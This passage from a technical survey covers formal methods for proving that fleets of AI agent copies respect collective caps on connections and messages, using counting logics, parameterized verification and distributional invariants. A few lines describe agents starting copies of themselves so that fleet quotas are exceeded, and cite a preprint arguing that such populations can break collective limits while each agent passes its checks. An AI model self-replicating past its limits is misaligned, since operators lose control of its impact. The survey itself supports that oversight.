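The variables π₁ to πₖ name reference traces that satisfy φ. The expression #σ : A. ψ is the number of traces σ that satisfy ψ and differ from one another in the facts listed in A. The counting quantifier adds no expressive power, since an equivalent HyperLTL formula exists with n + k + 1 universal quantifiers in place of the count. But the formula with the count hardly grows with n, because n appears in it only as a number.

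Writing the connection limit in this form takes some care. The count comes before the temporal operators, so one can't simply write "at every step, the count is at most five". An obvious attempt is to count the traces that overlap with a reference trace:

∀π. #σ : A. ◇(conn(π) ∧ conn(σ)) ≤ 5

This is too strict, because a copy that stays connected all day might overlap with ten others in turn, even if no more than two are ever connected at once.

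The operator can fix this by adding a marker to the model. Let now be a fact that is true at exactly one step of each trace, and let the model include every trace with the marker at every possible step. The limit becomes

∀π. #σ : A. ◇(now(π) ∧ conn(σ)) ≤ 5

where A leaves out the marker. The reference trace π picks a step, and the quantifier counts the traces with a connection at that step.

The choice of A determines what the quantifier counts. If A contains everything in the log, the quantifier counts distinct logs, so two copies with identical logs count once, and one copy that could produce many different logs counts many times. A copy that connects at noon and may reconnect at any later time has infinitely many possible traces with a connection at noon, so the count can be infinite. If A contains only the copy's identifier, the quantifier counts the copies that could be connected at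 that step. This is closer to the purpose of the cap, but it still doesn't account for any coordination between the copies.

The same applies to caps on distinct items. If A records the outside address in each message, the quantifier counts distinct sequences of addresses, so two traces that contain the same two addresses in opposite orders count as two. To count addresses, the operator must model each trace so that it contains a single address, at a fixed step.

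The model-checking algorithm looks for reference traces for which the count exceeds n. It composes k + 1 copies of the system, one for each reference trace and one for σ, however large n is. It then builds an automaton that accepts the combinations of traces satisfying both φ and ψ.

The algorithm first checks whether the count is infinite. This happens when the automaton can repeat one loop any number of times before entering another, and each number of repetitions produces a different σ for the same reference traces. Any finite upper limit then fails.

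If the count is finite, it is at most 2 to the power of the number of states in the automaton. The algorithm starts from the loops in which accepted traces end and works backwards, counting the different sequences that lead to them. It stores the counter in binary, so its memory use grows only logarithmically with n, though it can grow polynomially with the size of the system.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype of their counting tool on a checker for 8-bit passcodes. The requirement limited how many bits an attacker could learn about the passcode, and each additional bit doubled the number of distinguishable traces allowed. They compared the tool with an existing HyperLTL model checker, with a one-hour limit on each run.

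| Limit on the leak | Quantifiers in HyperLTL | Existing tool | Counting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| 2 bits | 4 | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1.3 s | 2 s |
| 4 bits | 16 | 97 s | 4 s |
| 5 bits | 32 | over an hour | 8 s |
| 6 bits | 64 | over an hour | 335 s |
| 8 bits | 256 | over an hour | over an hour |

Counting clearly helps at four to six bits, but at eight bits both tools failed even on this small program. The times measure only how quickly the tools found violations. The prototype stopped as soon as it had counted more traces than the limit allowed, and every run that finished ended in a violation. The experiment didn't time any run showing that the limit holds, which is the result an operator needs to verify a cap.

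### Limits that depend on the number of copies

A limit such as "at most a quarter of the copies" depends on the number of copies, N. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (Sahai, Subramanyan and Sinha, 2020) extends the counting quantifier so that the limit can be an expression over the system's own variables, such as N/4. One proof then covers every value of N. No HyperLTL formula with a fixed number of trace variables can express such a requirement.

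The quantifier also contains an explicit test for when two traces count as different. The test must sort the traces into groups, and each group counts once. To count copies, an operator can use "the identifiers differ" as the test.

The method replaces the difficult task of counting traces with the easier one of counting labels. To prove an upper limit, the verifier describes a set of labels with a logical formula, then proves that every counted trace has a label from the set and that different traces have different labels. The number of traces is then at most the number of labels.

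The timetable with five groups of 200 copies is a simple case, where each copy's label is its position in its group, from 1 to 200. If no two copies that may connect in the same minute share a position, at most 200 copies can connect in that minute. The verifier compares two copies at a time instead of 201.

To prove a lower limit, the verifier instead shows that every label has a matching trace and that different labels lead to different traces. Sahai and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a prover, Peggy, tries to convince a colour-blind verifier, Victor, that two hats differ in colour. In each round, Victor either switches the hats behind a curtain or leaves them, and asks Peggy which he did. If the hats are the same colour, she can only guess.

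For R rounds and a fixed series of choices by Victor, only one series of answers lets a cheating Peggy succeed. At least 2^R − 1 other series must expose her. Each of these is labelled with a string of R bits that marks the rounds she gets wrong, so the string with no errors is excluded. Adding a round doubles the number of strings, so by induction there are 2^R − 1 labels for every R. If all answers are equally likely, Peggy's chance of success is at most 2^−R.

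Sahai and colleagues used the method on five systems, and the automatic checks took four to ten seconds per system. One was the passcode checker from the earlier experiment, now with passcodes of any length. The largest was Path ORAM, a scheme that hides a client's choice of blocks from the storage server. They proved that every sequence of accesses the server might observe is compatible with at least (b − 1)! different sequences of client requests, where b is the number of stored blocks.

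Those times don't include the work researchers did by hand to choose the labels, relate them to traces and supply invariants. The Path ORAM proof needed 142 such annotations. The researchers report that each step requires insight into the particular application. A timetable or rate limiter has a clear structure that suggests suitable labels, but a trained model's behaviour usually doesn't, so this method is better suited to the software that controls the copies than to the policy itself.

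### Probabilities

A deployment may respect a cap on most days without being guaranteed to respect it always. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) propose *HyperPCTL*, a logic for requirements about probabilities across several executions. It applies to Markov chains, which give the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A variable σ names a starting state instead of a whole trace, and P(φ) is the probability that a random path satisfies φ.

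The logic allows addition, subtraction and multiplication of probabilities, and comparisons between the results. This is enough for a limit on the expected number of messages. Let sⱼ be true once a copy has sent at least j messages today. The limit is

∀σ. start(σ) → P(◇s₁(σ)) + P(◇s₂(σ)) + … + P(◇s₅₀(σ)) ≤ 10

The sum is the expected number of messages, because a day with three messages makes exactly s₁, s₂ and s₃ true. If a copy sends 50 messages with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, each of the 50 terms is 0.2 and the sum is 10.

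Multiplication also makes it possible to limit the variance, which measures how far the number of messages varies around its mean. Weighting the term for sⱼ by 2j − 1 gives its expected square, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance. For this copy the variance is 500 − 100 = 400, so the total for a thousand independent copies has a standard deviation of about 632.

HyperPCTL can also limit the probability that too many copies connect. For 20 copies, an operator could write

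∀σ₁ … ∀σ₂₀. (all are starting states) → P(○ at least six of conn(σ₁), …, conn(σ₂₀)) ≤ 0.02

If each of the 20 copies independently connects at the next step with probability 0.1, the probability that at least six connect is about 1.1%, so the requirement holds. The same deployment would violate the first HyperLTL formula because all 20 could connect.

In HyperLTL, two variables that name the same trace describe two copies that do exactly the same thing. Two variables can name the same starting state in HyperPCTL without causing a problem, because they describe copies that begin alike and then make separate random choices. These choices are independent because HyperPCTL multiplies the copies' transition probabilities. To describe copies that react to the same news event, the operator has to model the whole deployment as one Markov chain and use a single variable.

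For a fixed formula, the time needed to check a chain grows polynomially with the chain's size. But the algorithm composes one copy of the chain for each variable, so the number of combined states again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No efficient algorithm is known for the hardest of these. The limit on expected messages avoids this difficulty because it uses only one variable. Expected values add up across copies, so the operator can multiply the result for one copy by the number of copies.

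A Markov chain must also assign a probability to every event outside the copies' control, such as how many customers write on a given day. A Markov decision process can leave some of these events without fixed probabilities, so a requirement can cover every way they might turn out. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour leave decision processes to future work, along with Markov chains that have costs. Their algorithm can therefore establish a cap only for one assumed pattern of incoming mail.

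### Quantitative language automata

In the languages described so far, a system either satisfies a specification or does not. *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) defines automata that assign a whole system a number that an operator can compare with a cap. Each automaton reads a trace step by step, and each transition has a weight, such as the number of messages sent at that step. Three aggregators turn these weights into one number.

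The run aggregator combines the weights along one run of the automaton. It might take the largest weight, the long-run average or a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less. An automaton may have several runs on the same trace, and the word aggregator combines their values. ("Word" is the usual term for a trace in automata theory.) The language aggregator combines the values of all the traces the system can produce. The main choices for the word and language aggregators are the highest, lowest and expected values.

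To limit expected cost, let each step be one day and let its weight be the number of messages sent that day. The operator takes the long-run average along each trace and the expected value over traces:

E over traces t of (long-run average of messages per day in t) ≤ 10

An agent that sends 50 messages with probability 0.2 each day, and otherwise none, averages 10 messages a day, which meets the limit. If the language aggregator instead takes the highest value over all possible traces, the result is 50, because the agent could send 50 messages every day. Changing this one aggregator turns a limit on the average into a limit on the worst case. Ahmadian and Torfah's logic can also express both limits, but they designed it for checking by sampling.

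Henzinger and colleagues study how hard it is to compute the value exactly for a finite-state system. The answer depends on the combination of aggregators:

| Value of one run | Same aggregator over runs and traces | Highest over one, lowest over the other | Highest or lowest over runs, expected over traces | Expected over runs, highest or lowest over traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest weight | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
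| Long-run average | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Discounted sum | polynomial time | open | open | open |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every instance of it. Most of the open cases for discounted sums are at least as hard as a well-known unsolved problem about weighted automata.

Simple caps fall in the polynomial column. If the trace determines the size of the effect, the automaton has only one run on each trace, so the word aggregator makes no difference and the operator can choose the same aggregator for runs as for traces. The difficult cases are those where the trace leaves the size of the effect uncertain, as when a log records that an agent sent a message to a mailing list but not how many people were on it.

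Even when an algorithm can compute the worst value, there may be no trace that reaches it. Suppose an agent sends 50 messages a day until an operator shuts it down, which always happens eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9, each day's messages count for 90% as much as those of the day before. The discounted total gets closer to 500 the longer the agent runs but never reaches it, so an auditor can't produce a log that shows the worst case.

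Henzinger and colleagues point out that the counting logics and their own automata cover different requirements. The counting logics can limit how many traces stand in some relation, but they can't express averages or extreme values over a whole system. The automata can express both, but with the available aggregators they can't count traces or express variance, which combines several expected values.

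This doesn't rule out a limit on how many copies connect at once. If each trace is a joint run, the automaton can use the number of connected copies as the weight. The peak number of connections is then the largest weight in each run, maximized over all joint runs, and it must be at most five. If the weight is instead 1 at steps with more than five connections and 0 at all other steps, the expected value of the largest weight in a run is the probability that the deployment ever exceeds the limit. Both values can be computed in polynomial time in the size of the joint model, but that model can be exponentially large in the number of copies.

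### Hyper Hoare Logic

In Hoare logic, {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, it finishes in a state that satisfies Q. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) lets P and Q describe sets of states rather than single states. There, {P} C {Q} holds if, whenever a set S of initial states satisfies P, the set of all final states that C can reach from S satisfies Q.

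This makes it possible to state a cap for a population, with one initial state for each copy. Consider a very simple email agent:

C: if urgent = 1 then n := 50 else n := 0

Here n is the number of messages the copy sends. Suppose 1,000 copies run and at most 200 of them have an urgent task. The mean should then be at most 10 messages per copy:

{ S has 1,000 states, at most 200 with urgent = 1 } C { the sum of n over S is at most 10 × |S| }

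where |S| is the number of states in the set. As written, the statement is false. The final states form a set, so identical states merge. If the 1,000 initial states differ only in urgent and in the old value of n, the program overwrites n and leaves just two final states, one with 50 messages and one with none. Their mean is 25.

A logical variable solves the problem. It is part of the state but can't appear in the program, so the program can't change it. If the precondition requires every copy to have a different identifier in such a variable, the final states remain distinct and the statement is true.

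The proof follows the program's two branches. Let a be the number of copies with an urgent task. The first branch keeps those a states and sets n to 50 in each, and the second keeps the other 1,000 − a states and sets n to 0. Under Dardinier and Müller's rule for a choice between branches, the final set is the union of a set satisfying the first branch's postcondition and a set satisfying the second's. The identifiers prevent states from merging, so the union has 1,000 states and the total of n is 50a. Since a is at most 200, the total is at most 10,000 and the mean is at most 10.

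The proof also depends on a rule that fixes a before the program splits. Without this rule, each branch could have a different value of a, and the proof could no longer relate the two sizes. Ordinary Hoare logic uses the same postcondition for both branches, which doesn't work for statements about the size of a set. For example, two branches may each end in exactly one state, while the choice between them ends in two.

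This cap doesn't reduce to a quota of 10 messages per copy, because the precondition rules out all 1,000 copies having urgent tasks. But the cap is only as reliable as that precondition. On the day of a product recall, 600 copies might have urgent tasks, and the proof would no longer apply.

Random behaviour causes another difficulty because the final set contains every outcome that each copy could reach, without its probability. If every copy may send either 0 or 50 messages, each contributes two final states and the mean over the set is 25, even if the copies almost never send anything. An operator can avoid this by recording the random choices in the initial state, so that each copy has only one outcome. The precondition must then limit how many copies receive choices that lead to 50 messages.

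The logic can also limit the number of different outputs without fixing the limit in advance. In one of Dardinier and Müller's examples, a program with public input v may have at most v + 1 different outputs, and a further statement requires exactly v + 1. They say no earlier Hoare logic could relate an unbounded number of executions in this way.

An Isabelle/HOL proof shows that the logic is sound and complete, so it can prove every true statement of this form and no false ones. If a statement is false, the logic can disprove it by proving another statement. However, completeness doesn't make the proofs automatic. P and Q may be any mathematical conditions on sets, and someone still has to prove that one condition implies another.

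The basic logic covers only executions that finish and compares only their initial and final states. It can express a limit on a daily total if each day is a separate program run, but it can express a limit on simultaneous connections only if the program stores the highest number of connections in a variable. The programming language has no commands for running copies in parallel, so to verify copies that share a counter, the operator would have to write one larger program that simulates all of them and every order in which they might use the counter.

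## What can be proved when the number of copies is large or unknown

A proof about copies that share a server or a counter needs a model of all the copies together. If each copy can be in any of 10 states, 1,000 copies have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, too many for any computer to examine. A verifier can shrink this number by counting the copies in each state instead of following every copy. Counting also lets a verifier prove some caps for every number of copies at once.

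### A fixed number of copies

The counting abstraction records how many copies are in each state, but not which copies they are. Suppose each email agent is always in one of three states: idle, waiting for the mail server, or connected to it. The abstract state of 1,000 agents then consists of three numbers, such as (700, 150, 150). If one idle agent starts to wait, the abstract state becomes (699, 151, 150), whichever agent it was.

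With N copies and q states per copy, the number of abstract states is

(N + q − 1)! / (N! × (q − 1)!)

For three states and 1,000 copies, this gives 501,501 abstract states, while the full model has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, a number with 478 digits. For 10 states, the abstraction reduces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states to about 3 × 10²¹. Visiting all of those at a billion per second would still take about 90,000 years, so the model must have few states per copy.

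The abstraction is exact for a counting constraint if copies in the same state have the same options and affect one another only through the number of copies in each state. The connection limit depends only on the third number, the number of connected copies. But a rule that no copy may stay connected for more than an hour depends on how long each copy has been connected, and the three numbers don't show whether the same 150 copies have been connected the whole time.

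A daily total depends on the past, so the model has to store it. If each copy's state includes the number of messages it has sent today, from 0 to 50, then 1,000 copies have about 10⁸⁶ abstract states even without any other information. Keeping one running total for the whole fleet instead multiplies the number of abstract states by only 10,002, since the count can stop at 10,001, when the fleet has already exceeded the cap. This works only if a copy's next action doesn't depend on how many messages that copy has already sent, so it doesn't work for copies with personal quotas.

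A trained policy doesn't come with a short list of states, so someone has to construct the finite model that the verifier checks. A cautious model allows every action that the surrounding software permits in each state. A cap proved for this model holds whatever the trained policy does within those permissions, but the verifier may reject a cap that the policy would respect in practice.

### Any number of copies

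An operator who adds copies to meet demand doesn't know the number of copies, N, in advance, and a check for 1,000 copies doesn't cover 1,001. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) surveys methods that cover every N at once. All copies run the same finite-state program, and the coverability problem is to decide whether, for some N, at least one copy can reach an unsafe state. For a cap of B, the corresponding question is whether, for some N, B + 1 copies can be in the same state at the same time.

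If the copies don't coordinate, any number of them can follow the same trace. So if one copy can connect, 201 copies can all connect and break a limit of 200 connections. The only limit on connections that uncoordinated copies are sure to satisfy, however many run, is a complete ban.

Letting copies communicate doesn't necessarily limit how many of them can be in the same state. In rendez-vous communication, two copies meet, one passes a value to the other, and both change state. Esparza explains that when one copy makes a move, any number of others may make the same move immediately afterwards. So if all the copies start in the same state, any state that one of them can reach can hold any number of them at once.

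The same is true of shared memory that copies read and write without a lock. Suppose the memory holds a count of open connections. Two copies may both read 199 before either updates the count, and then both connect, which makes 201 connections.

A lock changes this because only one copy can hold it at a time, and only the holder can use the shared memory. In Esparza's example, all the copies compete for the lock. The first to get it writes a note that a leader exists and moves to a special state. Any copy that gets the lock later finds the note, so at most one copy ever enters the special state, however many are running.

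Tokens extend this to larger limits. Suppose the mail server starts with 200 tokens, and a copy must take one to connect and return it when it disconnects. At every step,

free tokens + connected copies = 200

The number of free tokens plus the number of connected copies is always 200. This is true at the start, when no copy is connected, and it stays true because each connection uses one token and each disconnection frees one. The number of free tokens can't be negative, so at most 200 copies are connected at any time. The proof doesn't depend on N, the total number of copies, so it holds for a thousand copies or a billion.

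The proof assumes that two copies can't take the same token, that no copy connects without one, and that nobody creates additional tokens. Esparza mentions that in systems whose members may leave at any time, a copy may leave without returning a lock and block all the others. A copy that disappears with a token doesn't break the cap, but it permanently reduces the number of connections available to the rest.

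### Searching backwards from a violation

In larger programs the right equation may be hard to find. Esparza describes an algorithm that doesn't need one. It starts from the violation and works backwards to find every situation that could lead to it.

A small case shows how the search covers every N. Suppose there are two tokens and at most two copies may connect. Let t be the number of free tokens, i the number of idle copies and c the number of connected copies. Connecting lowers t and i by 1 and raises c by 1, and disconnecting does the reverse. The violation is c ≥ 3, and the search proceeds as follows:

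1. One connection before the violation, the deployment must have t ≥ 1, i ≥ 1 and c ≥ 2.
2. One connection earlier, it must have t ≥ 2, i ≥ 2 and c ≥ 1.
3. One connection earlier still, it must have t ≥ 3 and i ≥ 3.
4. Going back any further, through connections or disconnections, only produces situations that these conditions already cover.

The deployment starts with t = 2 and c = 0, which meets none of the conditions, whatever the value of i. The cap therefore holds for every number of copies. If the operator had issued three tokens by mistake, the condition in step 3 would hold at the start for any deployment of three or more copies, and the search would produce a violation in which three copies connect one after another.

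The search works because every condition sets only minimum numbers. If a deployment can reach a violation, it can still reach one with more idle copies or more tokens. A theorem about such conditions guarantees that the search stops finding new conditions after finitely many steps. But the number of steps can be enormous and depends on how the copies communicate.

| How the copies communicate | Can identical copies single out one of their number? | Difficulty of coverability for every N |
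|---|---|---|
| Broadcast that every copy must receive | Yes | Decidable, but the time can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Shared memory with a lock | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Rendez-vous, with one special copy from the start | Not necessary | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Shared memory without a lock, with special copies from the start | Not necessary | NP-complete |
| Rendez-vous, all copies starting alike | No | Polynomial time |
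| Shared memory without a lock, all copies starting alike | No | Polynomial time |

EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input, which here is the program that one copy runs. *Checking Presence Reachability Properties on Parameterized Shared-Memory Systems* (2023) credits German and Sistla, whose work began the field, with finding that the check for rendez-vous systems needs exponential memory when there is a special copy, called a leader, and only polynomial time when there is none.

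The two polynomial cases are of little use to an operator who wants to allow a limited number of connections. In both cases, a state is either unreachable or can hold any number of copies at once, so the only cap the check can confirm for every N is zero. Enforcing a higher cap requires a lock, a token or a special copy, any of which makes the check take more computation.

The high figures describe the worst case. Esparza reports that researchers have used coverability algorithms, with approximations, to verify a large number of programs with many parallel threads.

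These results all assume that the copies are interchangeable. If each copy has a number that the program can use, for example to send a message to the copy with the next number, it becomes undecidable whether some copy reaches the unsafe state. Esparza's proof arranges the copies in a row and has each one store a single cell of a computer's memory tape. Together they can carry out any computation, so a method that always predicted whether a copy reaches the unsafe state would also solve the halting problem. Identifiers that appear only in logs don't make the problem undecidable, because the copies don't act on them.

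The copies must also be finite-state. If each copy can lock a shared memory and has a private counter it can raise, lower and test for zero, two copies can together carry out any computation. An AI agent with a long memory and its own files is far more complex than these copies, so the methods apply only to simplified models of it.

### Tokens that the copies create themselves

The token proof depends on a supply that exists before any copy acts. Roupin (2026), in *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, studies copies that share counters starting at zero. A copy can raise a counter by 1, or lower it by 1 if it is positive. In some versions, a copy can also test whether a counter is zero.

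Without the zero test, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether some number of copies can bring one of them into a given state. If one copy can raise a counter, extra copies can run first and raise it as high as necessary, so that counter never blocks the others. The algorithm finds such a counter, ignores it from then on and looks for the next. With k counters, it finishes after at most k rounds.

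The same fact prevents these counters from enforcing a cap. Tokens left over from earlier groups of copies never block a later group, so if one group can get a member connected, 201 such groups can do so one after another and exceed the limit of 200.

Roupin observes that a counter starting at 1 would make a large difference, because the first copy to lower it becomes distinguishable from all the others and the reachability problem becomes harder. A supply of 200 tokens has the same effect, but the simple equation for the mail server makes a general algorithm unnecessary.

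Real software uses zero tests. For example, an agent tests a counter for zero when it switches to a slower server because no connection is free. Roupin proves that no algorithm can decide the general problem when copies can test several counters for zero. The proof uses more counters for larger programs, and Roupin leaves open whether the result holds for a fixed number. The problem remains easy with a single counter, even with zero tests.

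A small change in how copies communicate can also make verification harder. In *Safety Analysis of Parameterised Networks with Non-Blocking Rendez-Vous*, Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2023) let a copy that requests a meeting change state even if no other copy can respond, much as an agent might send a message and carry on without waiting. This makes coverability EXPSPACE-complete instead of decidable in polynomial time. It remains decidable in polynomial time if no state allows a copy both to make a request and to answer one.

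### When the number of copies grows during a run

In these models N may be unknown, but it stays fixed during a run. AI agents may start more copies of themselves, and a quota of B/N set at the beginning then no longer guarantees that the total stays within B. If 1,000 email agents have quotas of 10 and each starts one new copy with the same quota, the fleet can send 20,000 messages instead of the intended maximum of 10,000.

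The operator can fix this by making each copy share its quota with the copies it starts. An agent with 10 messages left might keep five and give five to its new copy. The sum of the quotas remains 10,000 no matter how many copies there are, although the quotas eventually become too small to divide. The 200 connection tokens need no fix because a new copy starts without one.

A proof that holds for every N can also cover runs in which the number of copies grows. A finite run can start only finitely many copies, so a verifier can include them all from the beginning, marked "not yet started". This is valid if the new copies run the same program and the surrounding software limits what they inherit to a finite number of possibilities.

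Growth may also change which variants of an agent are common. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, argues that agents that reproduce can each pass their own safety checks while the population that grows from them breaks a collective limit.

### Sending one instruction to every copy

An operator might steer all the copies with a common instruction instead of letting them coordinate. Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues (2019) study this arrangement in *Controlling a Population*. Their work was inspired by a yeast experiment in which researchers could change the liquid around the cells but could not treat any cell separately.

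In the population control problem, a controller sees the state of every copy at each step and sends all the copies the same action. A copy may have several possible responses to an action, and an opponent chooses which one each copy makes. The controller wins if all the copies are in a target state at the same time. The problem is to decide whether the controller can win for every number of copies N.

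The controller here has to bring all the copies into one state only once, whereas a cap limits how many copies may be in a state at every step. The results are still relevant because they show how poorly success with a small population can predict success with a large one.

In one of the paper's examples, the controller's first action sends each copy to one of several middle states, and the opponent chooses which. The controller must then name one middle state. Any copy in that state is lost, and all the others move to the target. If there are five middle states and at most four copies, at least one state is empty, and the controller wins by naming it. With five copies, the opponent can put one in each state and the controller cannot win, even though tests with one to four copies would all have succeeded.

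Bertrand and colleagues prove that a controller that can win with m copies can also win with fewer. It uses its strategy for m copies and treats the missing ones as if they behaved exactly like the first. Therefore, if control fails for some number of copies, it also fails for every larger number, and the smallest number at which it fails is a cut-off.

The cut-off can be doubly exponential in the number of states. Bertrand and colleagues construct a series of programs whose size grows in proportion to n and whose cut-off is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 this is about 4.3 billion, so the controller would pass every test with fewer copies than that and still fail with larger numbers. They also prove a doubly exponential upper limit on the cut-off. Testing every number of copies up to that limit would be a valid method in principle, but nobody could carry it out.

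Their own algorithm tracks which states contain at least one copy and how copies have moved between them, rather than trying different sizes. It takes at most exponential time in the number of states. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. When control is possible for every N, the algorithm also produces a single strategy that works for all N without counting the copies in each state.

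Such a strategy can still be too slow to use. For one series of programs with n states, any controller needs at least m^((n−2)/2) steps to gather m copies. With 10 states and 1,000 copies, that is at least 10¹² steps.

A model with infinitely many copies would not avoid these difficulties. In another of the paper's examples, an action splits the copies between a left and a right state. The controller can then send the copies on the left to the target while those on the right return to the start. If the left is empty, it sends the copies on the right to the target instead. At least one copy reaches the target in each round, so 1,000 copies need at most 1,000 rounds. With an infinite population, infinitely many copies can land on each side every time, in which case the controller never finishes. The infinite model therefore gives the wrong answer for every finite population.

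### Population shares

Researchers often treat a very large population as if it were continuous, recording the share of copies in each state instead of their number. For a policy with fixed probabilities, a Markov chain then turns today's shares into tomorrow's:

next share of s = sum over all states u of (share of u) × (probability of moving from u to s)

If 20% of the agents are waiting and each waiting agent connects at the next step with probability 0.5, the waiting agents contribute 10 percentage points to the share of agents connected at that step. The starting shares determine all later shares.

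A cap on a share might require that at most 10% of the agents are connected at any time. No known algorithm can check this for every small chain. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, explain that deciding whether the share in state s never exceeds r, from given starting shares, is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which asks whether a particular entry of the matrices M, M², M³ and so on is always positive. They describe it as still open in general after 10 to 15 years of intense research.

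The connection exists because the shares after n steps are the starting shares multiplied by the nth power of the chain's matrix. A computer can calculate the first million powers, but the cap must also hold at every later step.

This difficulty doesn't arise for most chains and caps. The share in s eventually settles near one value or a repeating cycle of values. If every such value is below r, the verifier can calculate a step after which the share stays below r and check the earlier steps individually. If any is above r, the share exceeds the cap at some step, and the verifier can find that step by simulation. The difficulty remains when the share approaches r itself, perhaps swinging above and below its long-run course by smaller and smaller amounts. An operator can often avoid this by choosing a slightly different r.

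### Proving a limit on a share

Akshay and colleagues prove such limits with invariants. Their main example has three states. To relate it to email, let A mean that an agent is drafting, B that it is sending and C that it is resting. In the version without choices, every drafting agent sends at the next step, every sending agent then rests, and a resting agent starts a new draft with probability ½. Writing A, B and C for the current shares, the next shares are

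A′ = C/2, B′ = A, C′ = B + C/2

A third of the agents start in each state, and the share C must always be at least ¼, so at most three quarters of the agents may be drafting or sending at any time. C starts at 0.33 and continues with 0.50, 0.58 and 0.46, so the requirement seems to hold.

The obvious proof by induction fails. Suppose ¾ of the agents are drafting and ¼ are resting. The requirement holds, but at the next step C falls to ⅛. The proof has to exclude this situation, and Akshay and colleagues do so by adding the condition A ≤ C. Both conditions hold at the start, and each step preserves them:

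C′ − A′ = B ≥ 0

C′ − ¼ = ¼(C − A) + ¾B ≥ 0

The last line uses A + B + C = 1. The requirement therefore holds forever for these starting shares and any others that satisfy the two conditions.

The set of shares that satisfy both conditions is an inductive distributional invariant, meaning that it contains the starting shares, lies within the safe region and can't be left in one step. It is affine because linear inequalities define it. Akshay and colleagues prove that a requirement of this kind holds exactly when some inductive invariant exists. This is consistent with the hardness result because the invariant may have a complicated shape that no known algorithm can find.

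Their method therefore searches only for affine invariants. It writes each inequality with unknown coefficients, such as

c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃C ≥ 0

and looks for coefficients that meet the three conditions. The difficult part is that an inequality must survive a step from every point of the set, of which there are infinitely many. A result on linear inequalities from 1902, now known as Farkas' lemma, makes this finite. Roughly, one linear inequality follows from others exactly when it is a sum of them with non-negative weights. In the proof above, the weights are ¼ for C − A and ¾ for B. A solver then has to find only a finite list of coefficients and weights.

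The method can also choose the policy's probabilities, using either of two algorithms. The first looks for fixed probabilities and finds a solution whenever one exists with an affine invariant, if the user allows enough inequalities. The second lets the probabilities depend on the current shares, but it can miss solutions.

Some requirements need that second kind of policy. Suppose drafting agents may either send or continue drafting, the fleet starts with A = ¾ and B = ¼, and B must always equal ¼. The probability of sending must then be 1/(4A), which is ⅓ at the first step, then ½, ⅔, ⅘ and so on, so no fixed probability works. Each copy must have access to the fleet's current share of drafting agents or calculate it from the time since the start.

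Akshay and colleagues tested a prototype on five models, and it solved each in 2 to 10 seconds on an ordinary computer. The model meant to represent larger systems had 10 states. Three of the five were Markov chains, which have no choices. For the three-state model, they gave the solver the correct values of eight of the 92 unknowns to make its running time more consistent. They warn that restarting the solver could change the running time from seconds to hours. The experiments show that affine invariants exist for several non-trivial examples, but not that the method would work for a model with thousands of states.

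Before searching for an invariant, an operator can ask two easier questions: whether any starting shares allow the fleet to stay within a limit, and whether all starting shares within the limit do. *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Genest and Vyas, 2018) considers policies that may choose different actions for copies in different states. It proves that the first question can be decided in polynomial time and that the second is co-NP-complete, which is probably harder but still decidable. A no to the first question rules out the operator's own starting shares, and a yes to the second shows that they work.

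In the three-state example, some starts are safe and others are not. If the shares start at A = ¼, B = ¼ and C = ½, they never change, and the fleet stays within the limit. A fleet that starts with A = ¾ and C = ¼ breaks the limit at the next step whatever the drafting agents do. Answering these questions is therefore not enough, and the operator needs the invariant. If all copies must receive the same action regardless of their state, as in the yeast experiment, even whether a safe start exists becomes undecidable for limits that may include strict inequalities.

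*Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024) extends these certificates to fleets that must reach a target distribution while staying within a safe region. Its certificate combines an invariant with a number that falls by at least 1 at each step until the fleet reaches the target. For example, an operator could prove that the share of agents with a backlog falls below 5% without exceeding 20% on the way. Deciding whether such a certificate exists is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a long-standing open question closely related to Positivity.

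*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to a wider class of requirements, such as requiring that the backlog keep returning below 5%. Both works prove that a certificate exists exactly when the requirement holds, for policies that depend only on the current state and the current shares.

### Expected share and actual count

These proofs concern expected shares. If 1,000 copies follow the Markov chain independently, the chain gives the probability that each copy is connected at a given step, and the actual number connected varies around the corresponding average.

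Suppose an operator has proved that the expected share of connected copies never exceeds 9%, and the server accepts 100 connections. At a step where the expected share is exactly 9%, 1,000 copies make 90 connections on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The actual number exceeds 100 with probability about 12%, so the server can be overloaded even though the cap on the expected share holds.

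If the copies' states were also independent across steps, the chance of at least one overload in 10 steps would be about 73%. To bring the chance of an overload at a single step below one in a thousand, the operator would have to keep the expected share to about 7.3%, which would leave more than a quarter of the server's capacity unused on average.

The necessary margin between the expected share and the cap shrinks as the population grows, because independent variations largely cancel out. With an expected share of 9% and a cap of 10% of the fleet, the probability of exceeding the cap at a given step is about 29% for 100 copies and practically zero for 100,000. This improvement requires the copies to vary independently, so it disappears if one event can prompt them all to connect at once.

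If the server must never receive more than 100 connections, keeping the expected share of connected copies below the limit is not enough, whatever the margin. Each independent copy has a positive probability of being connected, so all 1,000 can be connected at the same step, however unlikely that is. To guarantee the limit, the copies must either coordinate, for example through 100 tokens, or follow a timetable that keeps most of them disconnected.

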